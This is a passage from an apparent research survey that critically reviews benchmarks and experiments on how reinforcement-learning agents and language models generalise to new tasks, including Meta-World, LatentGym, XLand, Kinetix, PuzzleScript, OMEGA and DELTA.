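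All Meta-World tasks share the same action and observation format, so one network can attempt all of them. Each action consists of four numbers, three for moving the hand and one for the gripper, and each observation consists of 39 numbers.

### What each Meta-World test holds back

Meta-World separates parametric variation, in which objects and goals move to new positions, from non-parametric variation, in which the task itself changes.

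- ML1 uses one task, such as pushing an object. The agent trains on 50 arrangements of the object and goal, then meets new arrangements.
- ML10 has ten training tasks and five different test tasks.
- ML45 has 45 training tasks and five different test tasks.

ML1 therefore tests new instances, while ML10 and ML45 hold out whole task families. But the designers deliberately chose training tasks that resemble the test tasks in structure, according to the Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*. In ML10, for example, the agent trains on opening a door and closing a drawer, then has to close a door and open a drawer, which is closer to recombining skills than to learning a new primitive.

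The standard test hides the task's name and the goal's position, so the agent has to work them out by trial and error. Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents to do this quickly. One standard method, MAML, looks for starting weights that a few training updates can adapt to any task. Another, RL², trains a network whose input includes its whole history of actions and rewards, so it can adapt without changing its weights.

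### Two sets of rewards under one name

In their original experiments, Yu and colleagues found that existing methods could learn individual tasks reasonably well but struggled with as few as ten at once. Later researchers often compared new methods with published scores. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of those comparisons were unsound because new reward functions had replaced the original ones without adequate documentation. For the pick-and-place task, the original reward reached about 1,200 per step, while the new one stays between 0 and 10.

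One affected comparison was between MOORE, which had a published score of 88.7% on ten tasks, and an older method, soft modularisation, which had 71.8%. The older score came from the original rewards and MOORE's from the new ones. When McLean and colleagues ran both methods with the new rewards, soft modularisation scored 84.9% and MOORE 83.2%. The comparison tested both methods on their training tasks, so it measured how well they learned many tasks rather than how well they generalised to new ones.

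For held-out tasks, McLean and colleagues ran MAML and RL² ten times each with both sets of rewards. They found no statistical difference between MAML with either set and RL² with the new one. RL² did much worse with the original rewards, about as badly as in the 2019 experiments. It receives the raw rewards as input, so the large range of the original rewards probably made training harder. Its poor 2019 result was therefore probably due more to the scale of the rewards than to unfamiliar tasks. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) had already attributed a change in baseline scores to the new rewards.

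McLean and colleagues also found that MAML did about equally well with 10, 25 and 45 training tasks. ML10 and ML45 also have different test tasks, so this result doesn't show that more training tasks are useless. A cleaner experiment would keep the same five test tasks and change only the number of training tasks.

### Scores on the held-out tasks

As with the four held-out Procgen games, one easy task among the five test tasks can account for much of the average. In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025), MAML succeeded 21.0% of the time on the training tasks and 13.2% on the test tasks. The 13.2% is the mean of 42% for closing a door, 20% for sweeping an object into a hole, 4% for opening a drawer, and zero for both pulling a lever and placing an object on a shelf.

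The paper attributes MAML's good result on closing a door to the task's similarity to opening one, which MAML had learned well. But MAML had also learned to close a drawer, with 55% success, and this hardly helped it open one. Perhaps closing a door is easier, since the arm only has to push, whereas to open a drawer it has to hold the handle and pull. One could test the two explanations by training one agent with door-opening and another without it, then comparing how well they close a door.

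Newer methods are not clearly better. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) ranks seven methods on each held-out ML10 task. MAML, from 2017, had the best average rank. On the shelf task, five of the seven had the same average rank, presumably because they nearly always failed.

In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent kept improving on the 45 training tasks of ML45 over 25 episodes, but its success on the five held-out tasks stayed near zero. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports over 50% success on held-out tasks in ML10 and ML45 for an agent whose memory keeps learning during the test. However, this agent could see the goal's coordinates, which the standard test hides. The paper compares it with older methods under the same conditions, so its advantage over them is meaningful, but its score is not directly comparable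 with scores from the standard test.

*Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains a policy by imitation instead of reinforcement learning and fine-tunes it on a few examples of each new task. The policy reached 56.8% on new tasks in ML10 and 37.5% in ML45, compared with 87.2% and 79.1% on the training tasks. A result with "ML45" in its name may not measure performance on new tasks. *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022), for example, used a version called "ML45-Train", which tests agents on the 45 training tasks because the held-out ones were so difficult.

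### LatentGym: a hidden pattern across games

Such tests are harder to interpret for language models, because a "new" game may have been described in the pretraining data. If training on one game improves a model's score on another, the model could have learned a rule that both games share, adapted to the format of the prompts and answers, or got better at using what it learned in pretraining.

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) controls at least what there is to learn. A model plays ten games in a row that share a hidden pattern, called the latent. In number guessing, for example, the model looks for a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether to go higher or lower. The answer is always 137 or 793, but this isn't in the prompt. A model that notices the pattern can try those two numbers first instead of searching the whole range.

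LatentGym has seven environments, and the training experiments use six of them: number guessing, the code-breaking game Mastermind, Hangman, Wordle, word ladders and the secretary problem. In the secretary problem, the model must accept or reject each of 20 scored candidates before seeing the next. In the seventh environment, the model chooses between slot machines with different odds.

Mittal and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B in two ways. In single-task RL, it plays one game at a time and gets a reward for that game. In cross-task RL, it plays ten related games with the earlier games still in its prompt, and training uses the total reward from all ten. The weights don't change during the test, so any improvement from game to game must come from the earlier games in the prompt.

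They then held out either a pattern or a whole environment. The table shows how much higher the total reward was after cross-task RL, averaged over the environments.

| Test | Gain over the untrained model | Gain over single-task RL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar environments and patterns | 99% | 39% |
| Familiar environments, new pattern | 55% | 26% |
| New environment | 14% | Not reported |

The total reward also depends on how well the model plays each game on its own. In number guessing, a correct guess on turn $t$ earns $1 - 0.02t$. Binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess, needs at most 10 guesses for 1,000 numbers and 14 for the largest ranges, which have about 10,000. A player using binary search could therefore earn at least 7.2 over ten games without ever noticing the pattern. After cross-task RL, the model averaged 5.78 on familiar patterns, so it could have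 raised its total a good deal just by searching more carefully.

Comparing the first and last games is more informative. In number guessing, the published figures imply that both trained models earned about 0.35 in the first game. By the tenth, the cross-task model earned 0.63 and the single-task model 0.31, which is good evidence that the cross-task model learned from the earlier games. In Wordle, the cross-task model improved only from about 0.55 to 0.61, while the single-task model fell from about 0.62 to 0.24. Nearly all of the cross-task model's advantage in Wordle therefore came from the single-task model's decline. The single-task model may have declined because it had never trained with a long record of earlier games in its prompt. Training a third model on ten-game sequences with no shared pattern would show how much of the benefit comes from getting used to long prompts.

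Mittal and colleagues also had one model play the first few number-guessing games and another continue from the record of those games. Replacing the single-task model with the cross-task model in the later games raised the reward in those games by 13% to 30%. Making the same replacement in the earlier games raised the later reward by only 0.7% to 17%. The cross-task model's advantage therefore came more from using information than from gathering it.

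The new patterns keep the rules of the game but can require a different strategy. In training for the secretary problem, the best candidate came first, came at a fixed early position, or was the only one with a score above 0.6. In the held-out pattern, each candidate was better than the one before, so the best strategy was always to wait for the last, which would earn 10 points over ten games. The untrained, single-task and cross-task models all earned between 4.3 and 4.5, so cross-task RL brought no benefit when the new pattern conflicted with strategies that had worked in training.

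The evidence for transfer to new environments is weaker. Mittal and colleagues trained on three environments and tested on a fourth. In Hangman, the trained model scored about 0.55 in the first game, against 0.36 for the untrained model, before there was any pattern to use. In number guessing, it still got slightly worse over the ten games, though much less so than the untrained model. A single-task model trained on the same three environments might have done equally well, since single-task RL on all four together raised the number-guessing total from 2.97 to 6.73, much of the way to the cross-task model's 7.92.

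### From Sokoban and Tetris to shopping

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tests transfer between more varied tasks. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on either Sokoban with one box on a 6×6 grid or a tiny version of Tetris. They tested both trained models on other games, Blocksworld with three blocks, shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), school mathematics and database queries. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

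| Test | Untrained | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, 8×8 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one block type | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two block types | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld in sentences | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld as a list | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld as a diagram | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
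| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

The researchers conclude that skills in spatial reasoning and planning transferred. But the three Blocksworld tests have the same rules and puzzles, and differ only in notation. If training on Sokoban had mainly taught the model to plan, its score should also have risen when the puzzles were written in sentences. It rose only for the list and the diagram, so the model may have become better at reading compact notation.

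The WebShop result is even more sensitive to format. The prompt in these tests included an instruction to write out reasoning before answering. Removing it raised the untrained model's score from 7.0% to 37.9%, a much larger gain than the 12 points from training on Sokoban. Models trained on Sokoban scored 41.8% and 43.8% without the instruction, so the benefit of training shrank to about 4 to 6 points. Format may not explain everything, however, because training on Sokoban also raised the score on Blocksworld in sentences from 34.0% to 44.9% without the instruction.

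The researchers also trained a model only on school mathematics and saw little or no improvement on Sokoban, Tetris or Blocksworld. Reinforcement learning on just any task is therefore not enough to improve performance on these games. But the mathematics problems did not use the games' answer format, so the gains from training on games could still come from learning that format. A better comparison would train a model on an unrelated task with the same prompts, answer format and turn-by-turn feedback as Sokoban.

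### A rulebook for a new game

*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) presents CEL, an agent in which a language model plays games without being told the rules. The model then uses a record of its play to revise a written rulebook and a list of strategies. Reinforcement learning also trains the model's weights.

To test transfer, Wang and colleagues trained CEL on Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, then froze its weights and had it play Minesweeper. The agent could still update its rulebook every five games. It won 46.9% of the Minesweeper games, compared with 53.5% for an agent trained on Minesweeper and 25.8% for an untrained model that received the correct rules. Wang and colleagues also report successful transfer from Minesweeper to Frozen Lake. The agent learns from its games during the test, so this is adaptation, although they call it zero-shot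 transfer.

The two games share few rules beyond moving or choosing squares on a grid and avoiding the dangerous ones. Training may have taught the model a general habit of working out consequences before acting, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or just given it practice with CEL's prompts. The untrained model in their comparison didn't write a rulebook or play repeated games, so the 21-point gain combines the effects of training and the rulebook. Running the untrained model with the same rulebook procedure would separate the two effects.

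Pretrained knowledge could also affect the results, because Minesweeper is famous and a model could recognise it from the board and recall how to play. Changing a rule could test this, for instance by making each number count the mines in its row instead of those in the neighbouring squares. An agent that was learning from its games would discover the change, while one that relied on memory would keep making the same mistakes.

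### Why mathematics improves more easily than puzzles

Transfer between broader subjects is very uneven. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, with 5,000 problems for each, and tested each resulting model on all four. Each cell below shows the percentage of correct answers at the start of training, then at the end.

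| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 / 66.3 | 10.7 / 19.6 | 21.3 / 30.3 | 2.1 / 5.9 |
| Science | 41.8 / 62.6 | 9.6 / 36.9 | 22.3 / 25.9 | 1.5 / 3.9 |
| Logic | 36.4 / 60.6 | 8.1 / 21.5 | 21.1 / 97.7 | 2.8 / 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 / 58.4 | 10.7 / 29.2 | 20.1 / 32.9 | 2.3 / 29.0 |

The logic problems concern islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. Training on them improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics raised the logic score by only 9 points. The logic problems were learnable, since a model trained on them solved nearly all the new ones.

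Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics, less science, and few puzzles of these kinds. On this view, training on logic makes the model better at using mathematics it learned in pretraining, rather than teaching it mathematics. The islander problems need a method that the model has to learn from similar problems.

Scores on GPQA, a science test, suggest that format also plays a part. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The model began at 8% to 11%, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Training on mathematics or logic raised the score to about 20%, and training on puzzles raised it to 29%. These gains could come almost entirely from learning to finish an answer in the required form.

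The order of training also matters. A model trained on science alone scored 38.3% on the science test, one trained on mathematics and then science scored 40.8%, and one trained on science and then mathematics scored 25.4%. The later mathematics training may have removed scientific skill or just disrupted how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

Rewarding a model only for giving complete answers in the right form, whether or not they are correct, would be one way to measure the effect of format. If its mathematics score then rose by about 20 points, format could explain the gain from training on logic or puzzles without any improvement in mathematical reasoning. Testing the pretraining explanation would require models whose pretraining data differ only in how much mathematics or how many logic puzzles they contain.

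## XLand, Kinetix and PuzzleScript: training on many sets of rules

Meta-World's designers had to program each of its 50 tasks by hand, and a language model's pretraining data may include descriptions of a "new" game. To avoid both problems, researchers design a small language for describing tasks, use a program to generate millions of tasks in it, and train a network on them starting from random weights. The network's abilities in a new game must therefore come from training on the other games.

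General Video Game AI, an early project of this kind, used a special description language to define a large set of arcade-style games. *PuzzleJAX* (Earle, Todd and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies of generalisation that used it, including the one by Justesen and colleagues in which agents overfitted to the difficulty they were trained on.

### XLand: many goals in one kind of world

DeepMind's XLand is a simulated 3D world with simple objects such as cubes and spheres. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is the terrain and the starting positions. The game gives each player a goal, which combines relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding" using "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent, and the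 other's is not to be seen.

An agent earns a point for every time step on which its goal is met, up to 900 per episode. It receives the goal as input but has to work out from what it sees whether the goal is met. This first version of XLand varies the goals but keeps the physics and controls fixed, so the world always responds to actions in the same way.

Most randomly generated tasks were too easy or too hard to learn from, so the training program ran the agent and a random policy ten times each on every candidate task. It kept a task only if the agent reliably beat the random policy but rarely got a high score, and the random policy did badly. The program adjusted the thresholds for these tests during training.

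Stooke and colleagues held out 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven sets of co-players, and 42 hand-designed tasks. The final agent earned some reward, which could be as little as one point out of 900, on 95% of the generated test tasks. The researchers found that the rest were impossible even for people. On the hand-designed tasks, which included Capture the Flag, the agent averaged 585 points.

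They also fine-tuned the agent on some of the hand-made tasks for 100 million steps, about half an hour of training. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while an agent trained from scratch for the same time reached 9%.

Some hand-made tasks contained situations that the generator could not produce. In training, for example, a ramp always led to the upper floors. In one test without a ramp, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues note that the throwing may just have been a habit of disturbing things when stuck. The agent failed on tasks that needed several ramps. It also fell into inescapable chasms, which no training world had contained.

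### AdA: rules the agent has to discover

In 2023 DeepMind added rules that vary between tasks to XLand and trained a new agent, AdA, on it. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues call these production rules in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Each rule has a condition and a list of objects that appear when the condition is met. For example, a rule could replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come near each other. A task can show the agent its rules or hide some or all of them, and the agent has to experiment to discover the hidden ones.

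AdA gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets after every trial, but the agent keeps its memory. It can therefore use up an object in one trial to find out what a rule does, then avoid that mistake in the next. An agent needs such restarts to discover an unknown rule in a game with irreversible moves.

AdA trained on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, and had up to six trials at each task. The training program kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to have the most left to gain, judged by its last trial, and often reused them. This worked much better than choosing tasks at random.

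The tests used 1,000 new tasks from the same generator and 30 single-player tasks designed by hand. AdA improved on over 80% of the generated tasks when given more trials, up to 13. On the hand-designed tasks, its median score rose about as quickly from trial to trial as that of human players. The human players reported lag in the game, so comparing improvement is more reliable than comparing scores.

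In one hand-made task, the agent must find out which objects to combine, and the wrong pair disappears. AdA tried different pairs in the early trials, then repeated the successful one more efficiently. After eight trials it did nearly as well as a version fine-tuned on the test tasks.

Training on a smaller pool of 200 million tasks gave lower scores, especially on the tasks where the agent did worst, so variety still mattered at that scale. The type of memory also mattered, since networks with attention, which can look back at particular past moments, could adapt in XLand and ordinary recurrent networks could not. This fits Cobbe and colleagues' suspicion that a different kind of memory might have helped in RandomMazes.

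People could solve a few of the hand-made tasks that AdA could not. One of these, Spacer Tool, requires the player to use one object to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. In early experiments, having a person demonstrate the solution first worked on some tasks, but it could not make up for gaps of this kind in AdA's training.

### XLand-MiniGrid and later work

DeepMind did not release XLand, and a single training run of AdA took five weeks. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt XLand's system of goals and rules on a two-dimensional grid, where one graphics processor can simulate millions of steps per second.

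In one of their tasks, the goal is to place a red circle next to a green circle, but there is no red circle on the grid. One rule turns a blue pyramid and a purple square into a red circle when they are next to each other. Another rule uses up the purple square if it is next to a yellow circle, which makes the task impossible until the next reset. The agent cannot see the goal or the rules.

The generator builds such tasks backwards from a goal. It picks rules that produce the objects the goal needs, then possibly more rules that produce the objects those rules need. It also adds misleading rules so that the agent can't succeed by trying everything. Nikulin and colleagues published four sets of at least a million tasks each, with up to 18 rules per task. Their own agents had much room for improvement, especially on new tasks. *XLand-100B* (2024), which introduced a large dataset of recorded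 play, reached a similar conclusion about methods that learn to adapt from such recordings.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) pretrained an agent on these tasks without reward from the environment, holding out 100,000 of a million combinations of goal, rules and objects. A second policy searched for goals that would still be hard for the agent after several attempts, and the agent practised on those of intermediate difficulty. This agent did better on held-out tasks than agents trained from scratch or with other ways of choosing goals, both immediately and after some practice.

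The kind of variety also matters. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* varies the layout of a simple coloured grid separately from the reward for each colour. Adding either layouts or reward functions improved generalisation, but closing the gap between training and test required many of both.

The field's progress since AdA is hard to judge. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the research that led to AdA, finds that the main algorithms used different benchmarks and performance measures, often without clear definitions.

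### Kinetix: random machines

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) varies the agent's body and surroundings instead of the goal. It builds every level from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters in a 2D physics simulator. The agent controls all the motors and thrusters, and must make the green shape touch the blue one without touching a red one. These few parts can make a walking robot, a pinball table or a car that has to jump a gap.

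A program generates levels at random, and many are trivial or impossible. The training method estimates the agent's success rate $p$ on each level and prioritises levels with a high $p(1-p)$. This value is 0 for levels the agent always or never solves, and peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$.

Matthews and colleagues trained their agents for five billion steps on random levels, then tested them on 74 hand-designed levels, grouped as small, medium or large by number of parts. Without further training, the agents solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones. They improved only slowly and unevenly on the large levels, perhaps partly because more of the large random levels were impossible, which left less to learn from.

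Kinetix tested whether an agent had learned to control unfamiliar bodies by placing a body in the middle of a level, with a target out of reach above it. The best the agent could do was move underneath the target. It did this very well with a hand-designed car and less well with a snake. With 2,000 randomly generated bodies, it moved towards the target more often than chance would explain, but much less reliably.

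Fine-tuning gave clearer gains. Matthews and colleagues fine-tuned an agent trained on medium levels on each large level separately. On average, it did much better than agents trained from scratch. Before fine-tuning, it failed on difficult versions of two standard walking and hopping robots. After fine-tuning, it succeeded on both, while agents trained from scratch could not succeed consistently. But on one level with a thruster and large obstacles, it learned more slowly than an agent trained from scratch.

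The level Car-Ramp shows how general training can help. The car first has to drive away from the target to gain enough speed for a jump, but the reward for getting closer discourages this. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. An agent trained on random large levels succeeded in about 5% of attempts before fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning could build on these successes, so a little fine-tuning made the agent reliable. But this happened on only 2 of the 74 levels.

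Training on more varied tasks may also make it harder for agents to keep learning. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) finds this overall, although it also finds that variety helps agents transfer what they have learned. In one of its experiments, agents train on ten sets of small Kinetix levels in succession, with between 1 and 65,536 levels per set.

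Vision-language models, which were not trained on random Kinetix levels, also do worse on levels with more parts. In *DeepPHY* (2025), OpenAI's o3 solved over 60% of small levels but under 15% of large ones. Newer models may do better.

### PuzzleScript: games people wrote

The generators behind XLand and Kinetix produce many tasks that no person would find interesting. PuzzleScript, which the game designer Stephen Lavelle released in 2013, is a language in which people write puzzle games. Each rule replaces one pattern of neighbouring squares with another. Sokoban needs only one:

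```
[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]
```

The vertical bar separates neighbouring squares, and `>` marks an object that is trying to move towards the next square in the pattern. If a player tries to move into a crate, the rule makes the crate try to move the same way. PuzzleScript automatically applies the rule in all four directions.

Suppose the player (P) stands to the left of a crate (C) with an empty square beyond it, as in `P C .`, and the user presses the right arrow key. The engine marks the player as trying to move right, and the rule marks the crate the same way. Both then move one square, giving `. P C`. If a wall is beyond the crate, neither can move, because the game file lists crates and walls as objects that can't share a square.

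In `P C C .`, the rule marks only the first crate. The second stays where it is and blocks the others. Sokoban therefore needs no separate rule against pushing two boxes at once. To allow it, a designer could add one line:

```
[ > Crate | Crate ] -> [ > Crate | > Crate ]
```

The engine repeats each rule until the rule changes nothing more, so the player could now push a row of any length. Designers have used such rules to create gravity, momentum and substances that spread across the board.

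Earle and colleagues collected over 8,000 PuzzleScript games and built PuzzleJAX, which runs most of them fast enough for reinforcement learning. They tested search, reinforcement learning and language models on about a dozen games.

Breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on, completely solved half of these games when limited to a million positions. It did poorly in games where the number of possible positions grows very quickly, such as one in which the player rakes every square of a sand garden without crossing squares already raked.

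Reinforcement learning did well in games with short solutions, but it often got stuck because the reward measured only apparent progress towards winning. In Sokoban, agents pushed crates towards the nearest targets even when the solution required moving them away first. In Atlas Shrank, the player has to build stairs out of boulders to reach a door. The agent stood on the ground floor underneath the door, since that was the closest it could easily get.

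Each agent trained on the game it played, so these results do not measure generalisation to new rules. Researchers could use PuzzleJAX to test that by training an agent on some games and evaluating it on others.

The experiment did not train the language models on these games. They received the board as text along with the game's rules, and had up to 100 moves per level. OpenAI's o3-mini won all its runs of Slidings (a game about sliding boulders), half its runs of Sokoban, and 25% of its runs of a Sokoban variant in which three crates in a row disappear. DeepSeek-R1 won 91% of its runs of Slidings. But all the models did badly on most of the other games. In one of these, the player only has to spell "cat" or "act", but can push some letters and only pull others.

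Earle and colleagues say that these results need updating with newer models. The set-up also made the games harder for the models than for people, because the models had no record of their earlier moves and could not undo a mistake. The number of moves was also limited. People's solutions to Atlas Shrank averaged 99 moves, so a model that played as people do would run out of moves on many levels.

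However, the games are public, so some may have been in the models' pretraining data. As with Minesweeper, changing a rule would help test this. Earle and colleagues describe a variant of Sokoban in which the player pushes a crate by moving away from it. They expect such reversed rules to be particularly hard for language models, but did not report testing this.

### When every task is a sentence in the same language

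Albrecht and colleagues say their survival game, Avalon, can test generalisation to new worlds for a familiar task, to new tasks similar to earlier ones, and to new combinations of tasks. For the last kind, they train agents on 16 basic tasks, such as climbing and throwing, and test them on four tasks that require several of these skills in sequence.

On a scale where random play scores 0 and people average 1, their best agent scored 0.27 on the basic tasks and 0.04 on the combined ones. Agents trained only on the basic tasks did at least as well on the combined tasks as agents that had also trained on those. That might suggest that combining skills is not the main difficulty, but the scores are too low to tell. If each skill worked 27% of the time, a sequence of two would work about 7% of the time and a sequence of three 2%, so weak basic skills could explain the whole drop. (The scores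 are not success rates, so this is only a rough comparison.)

Avalon does not include new rules, because its physics and reward are the same in every task. XLand-MiniGrid does change its rules, but *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the goals come from a fixed list, and *ARM-FM* (2025) describes the whole system as a formal language. A held-out task can combine that language's primitives in a new way, but it can't contain a new primitive unless the experimenter keeps some primitives out of training.

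Splitting tasks randomly into training and test sets does not ensure that the test tasks contain new rules. XLand-MiniGrid has 70 kinds of object (seven shapes in ten colours). If a rule turns two different objects into a third, there are 2,415 possible pairs and 68 possible results for each, or about 164,000 rules. A training set of 900,000 tasks can include many of these, so a test task may only combine rules that the agent has already met in other tasks.

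This resembles the easier of the two recombination tests by Gangloff and Hůla. Researchers could build a version of the harder one in XLand-MiniGrid by never putting two types of rule in the same training task. To test agents on a new primitive, they could leave one type of rule out of training, or add one that the rule language lacks, such as a rule that makes an object change by itself after ten steps.

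However, a task can be possible in training and still be new in practice. Matthews and colleagues say their generator could in principle produce all 74 hand-made Kinetix levels. They define a Kinetix task as just a starting state, so by that definition no level has new rules. But a random generator would almost never build a working car in front of a ramp. Similarly, XLand's rules allow Spacer Tool, but AdA had hardly ever met such a situation. How often an agent trained on something similar probably predicts its success better than whether the generator could have produced the test.

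Whether a rule is new to an agent also depends on what the agent can see. Adding the sticky boxes from the Sokoban example would take only a few more PuzzleScript rules, which make any crate next to a moving crate move the same way. A language model that receives these rules as text could work out what they do from symbols it already knows. An agent that sees only the board has to discover stickiness by pushing a box, so stickiness is a new primitive for that agent even though PuzzleScript can already express it.

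## Programming and data-structure problems: harder, recombined and new

When XLand or Kinetix tasks are split at random into training and test sets, we can't tell whether a test task is new to the agent or just a rearrangement of familiar parts. OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark, and DELTA, a programming benchmark, avoid this problem because their designers decide in advance how each test differs from training. Both have separate tests for harder problems, combinations of familiar skills, and problems that need a different method.

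### Three kinds of test in OMEGA

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted the three categories in *OMEGA* from Margaret Boden's work on creativity. They drew the training and test problems from 40 generators they wrote, each built around one solution method.

Exploratory generalisation means solving harder problems of a familiar kind. For example, a model trains on counting the rectangles whose sides lie on the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon. In the test it does the same for a twelve-sided figure.

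Compositional generalisation means combining skills that the model learned separately. One set of training problems asks for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, and another for the real roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

$$f(x) = x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1 \quad \text{and} \quad g(x) = x^4 - 3x^2 - 4.$$

The answer is $x^2+1$, since $f(x) = (x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and $g(x) = (x^2+1)(x^2-4)$. Comparing the polynomials' real roots doesn't work here, because the only real root of $f$ is 1 and those of $g$ are 2 and −2, so the two seem to have no common factor. The model has to factor both polynomials fully or use the procedure for whole numbers, which also works for polynomials.

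Transformative generalisation means giving up a familiar method for a different one. In training, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do case by case. In the test, it has $n-1$ copies of each of three letters and must count the words of length $n$. When $n$ is large, subtracting the impossible words from the total is much faster than going through the cases. Unlimited copies would allow $3^n$ words, and only the three that repeat a single letter $n$ times are now impossible, so the answer is $3^n - 3$. The mazes with loops were a similar test, since they had the same rules as in training but filling dead ends no longer worked.

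Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems for each kind of test, using the reinforcement learning method GRPO. Like the training of Wan-R1, GRPO favours attempts that score above the average for the same problem.

Gains on harder problems varied a lot. In logic puzzles, where the model had started at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 points at the training difficulty and 53 points one level up. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy on the third from 6% to 10%. Accuracy on the fifth level stayed at 3% even when training included the first four.

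On problems that combined two skills, accuracy mostly rose by about 6 points or less, even when the model had learned both skills well. It did not rise at all on the test with polynomial divisors. On problems that needed a new method, accuracy usually stayed near zero. The exception was finding the rank of a matrix, where accuracy fell by 30 points from 70% after training, apparently because training had strengthened a method that did not suit the test. Accuracy on familiar matrix-rank problems had risen by 56 points.

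### DELTA's bouncing balls

DELTA appeared three months later, from a team with several of the same members. For DELTA's tests of generalisation, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a model write programs that simulate bouncing balls (*RL Grokking Recipe*). Each prompt describes a container and the starting positions and speeds of one or more balls. The model writes a function that takes a time and returns the position of every ball. It gets a reward only if the function passes all the tests.

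The scenes fell into six families, each with one main feature: a rotating ball, a rotating container, a moving container, gravity, several containers, or several balls. The "balls" are small polygons, so their rotation matters. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 300 steps on 1,000 problems from each family, all at the lowest difficulty. For most of the first 200 steps it solved almost nothing, and then its pass rate jumped to about 70%. They call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long plateau.

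| Test | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Basic (training difficulty) | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Under 10% |
| Two familiar features combined, Basic | 60–70% |
| Periodic motion | Near zero |

The harder tiers change several things at once. In the gravity family, the container goes from three or four sides on Basic to seven or eight on Hard, and the ball's speed rises from 200–400 metres per second to 800–1,000. Gravity also gets stronger with each tier, and on Hard it is tilted, which is arguably a change of rule. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the fall from 70–85% to single digits. A computer runs the simulation, so extra bounces don't give the model more chances to make a mistake. But small inaccuracies in the program can grow with every bounce, so one that works for a few collisions may fail after many.

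The combined scenes included a container that both rotated and moved, and a moving container with gravity. Before training, the model solved almost none of them. If two features caused failures independently, each as often as it did alone, individual pass rates of 70% to 85% would give a combined rate of 49% to 72%. The measured rate of 60% to 70% is in the upper part of that range, so combining the features seems to have added little difficulty. This is only a rough check, since both features rely on the same collision code.

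The result for periodic motion is harder to interpret. In these scenes the ball repeats the same path forever, for instance straight up and down. Sun and colleagues think solving them requires discovering new invariants (quantities that stay the same throughout the motion). However, the physics is unchanged, so a correct simulator would handle a repeating path like any other. The test also used a different form of prompt and checked positions over several cycles, so the failures could come from the prompt or from accumulated errors. Testing the same scenes with the ordinary prompt would separate these explanations.

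### Why combinations worked in DELTA and not in OMEGA

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to how the skills must be combined. A program for a moving container with gravity needs code that moves the container and code that accelerates the ball, and both can go in one simulation loop. OMEGA was designed to exclude such combinations and includes only problems that a model could not solve by applying one skill and then the other.

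DELTA also used a newer model and trained it on a mixture of six families, whereas OMEGA trained on two skills at a time. Some of OMEGA's skills remained weak after training. Accuracy on pattern matching, for example, rose only from 6% to 22%, and a model could hardly do much better on a combination that depends on it. But weak skills can't be the whole explanation, because many of the other skills reached 69% or more and their combinations still barely improved.

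The choice of skills mattered within OMEGA too. The two best pairs of skills produced gains of 7.5 and 15 points on their combined problems. The gain shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in a pair with a related one, and often disappeared when they replaced both. A score for "compositional generalisation" therefore depends heavily on which skills the designer combines and how.

### New skills or sharper old ones?

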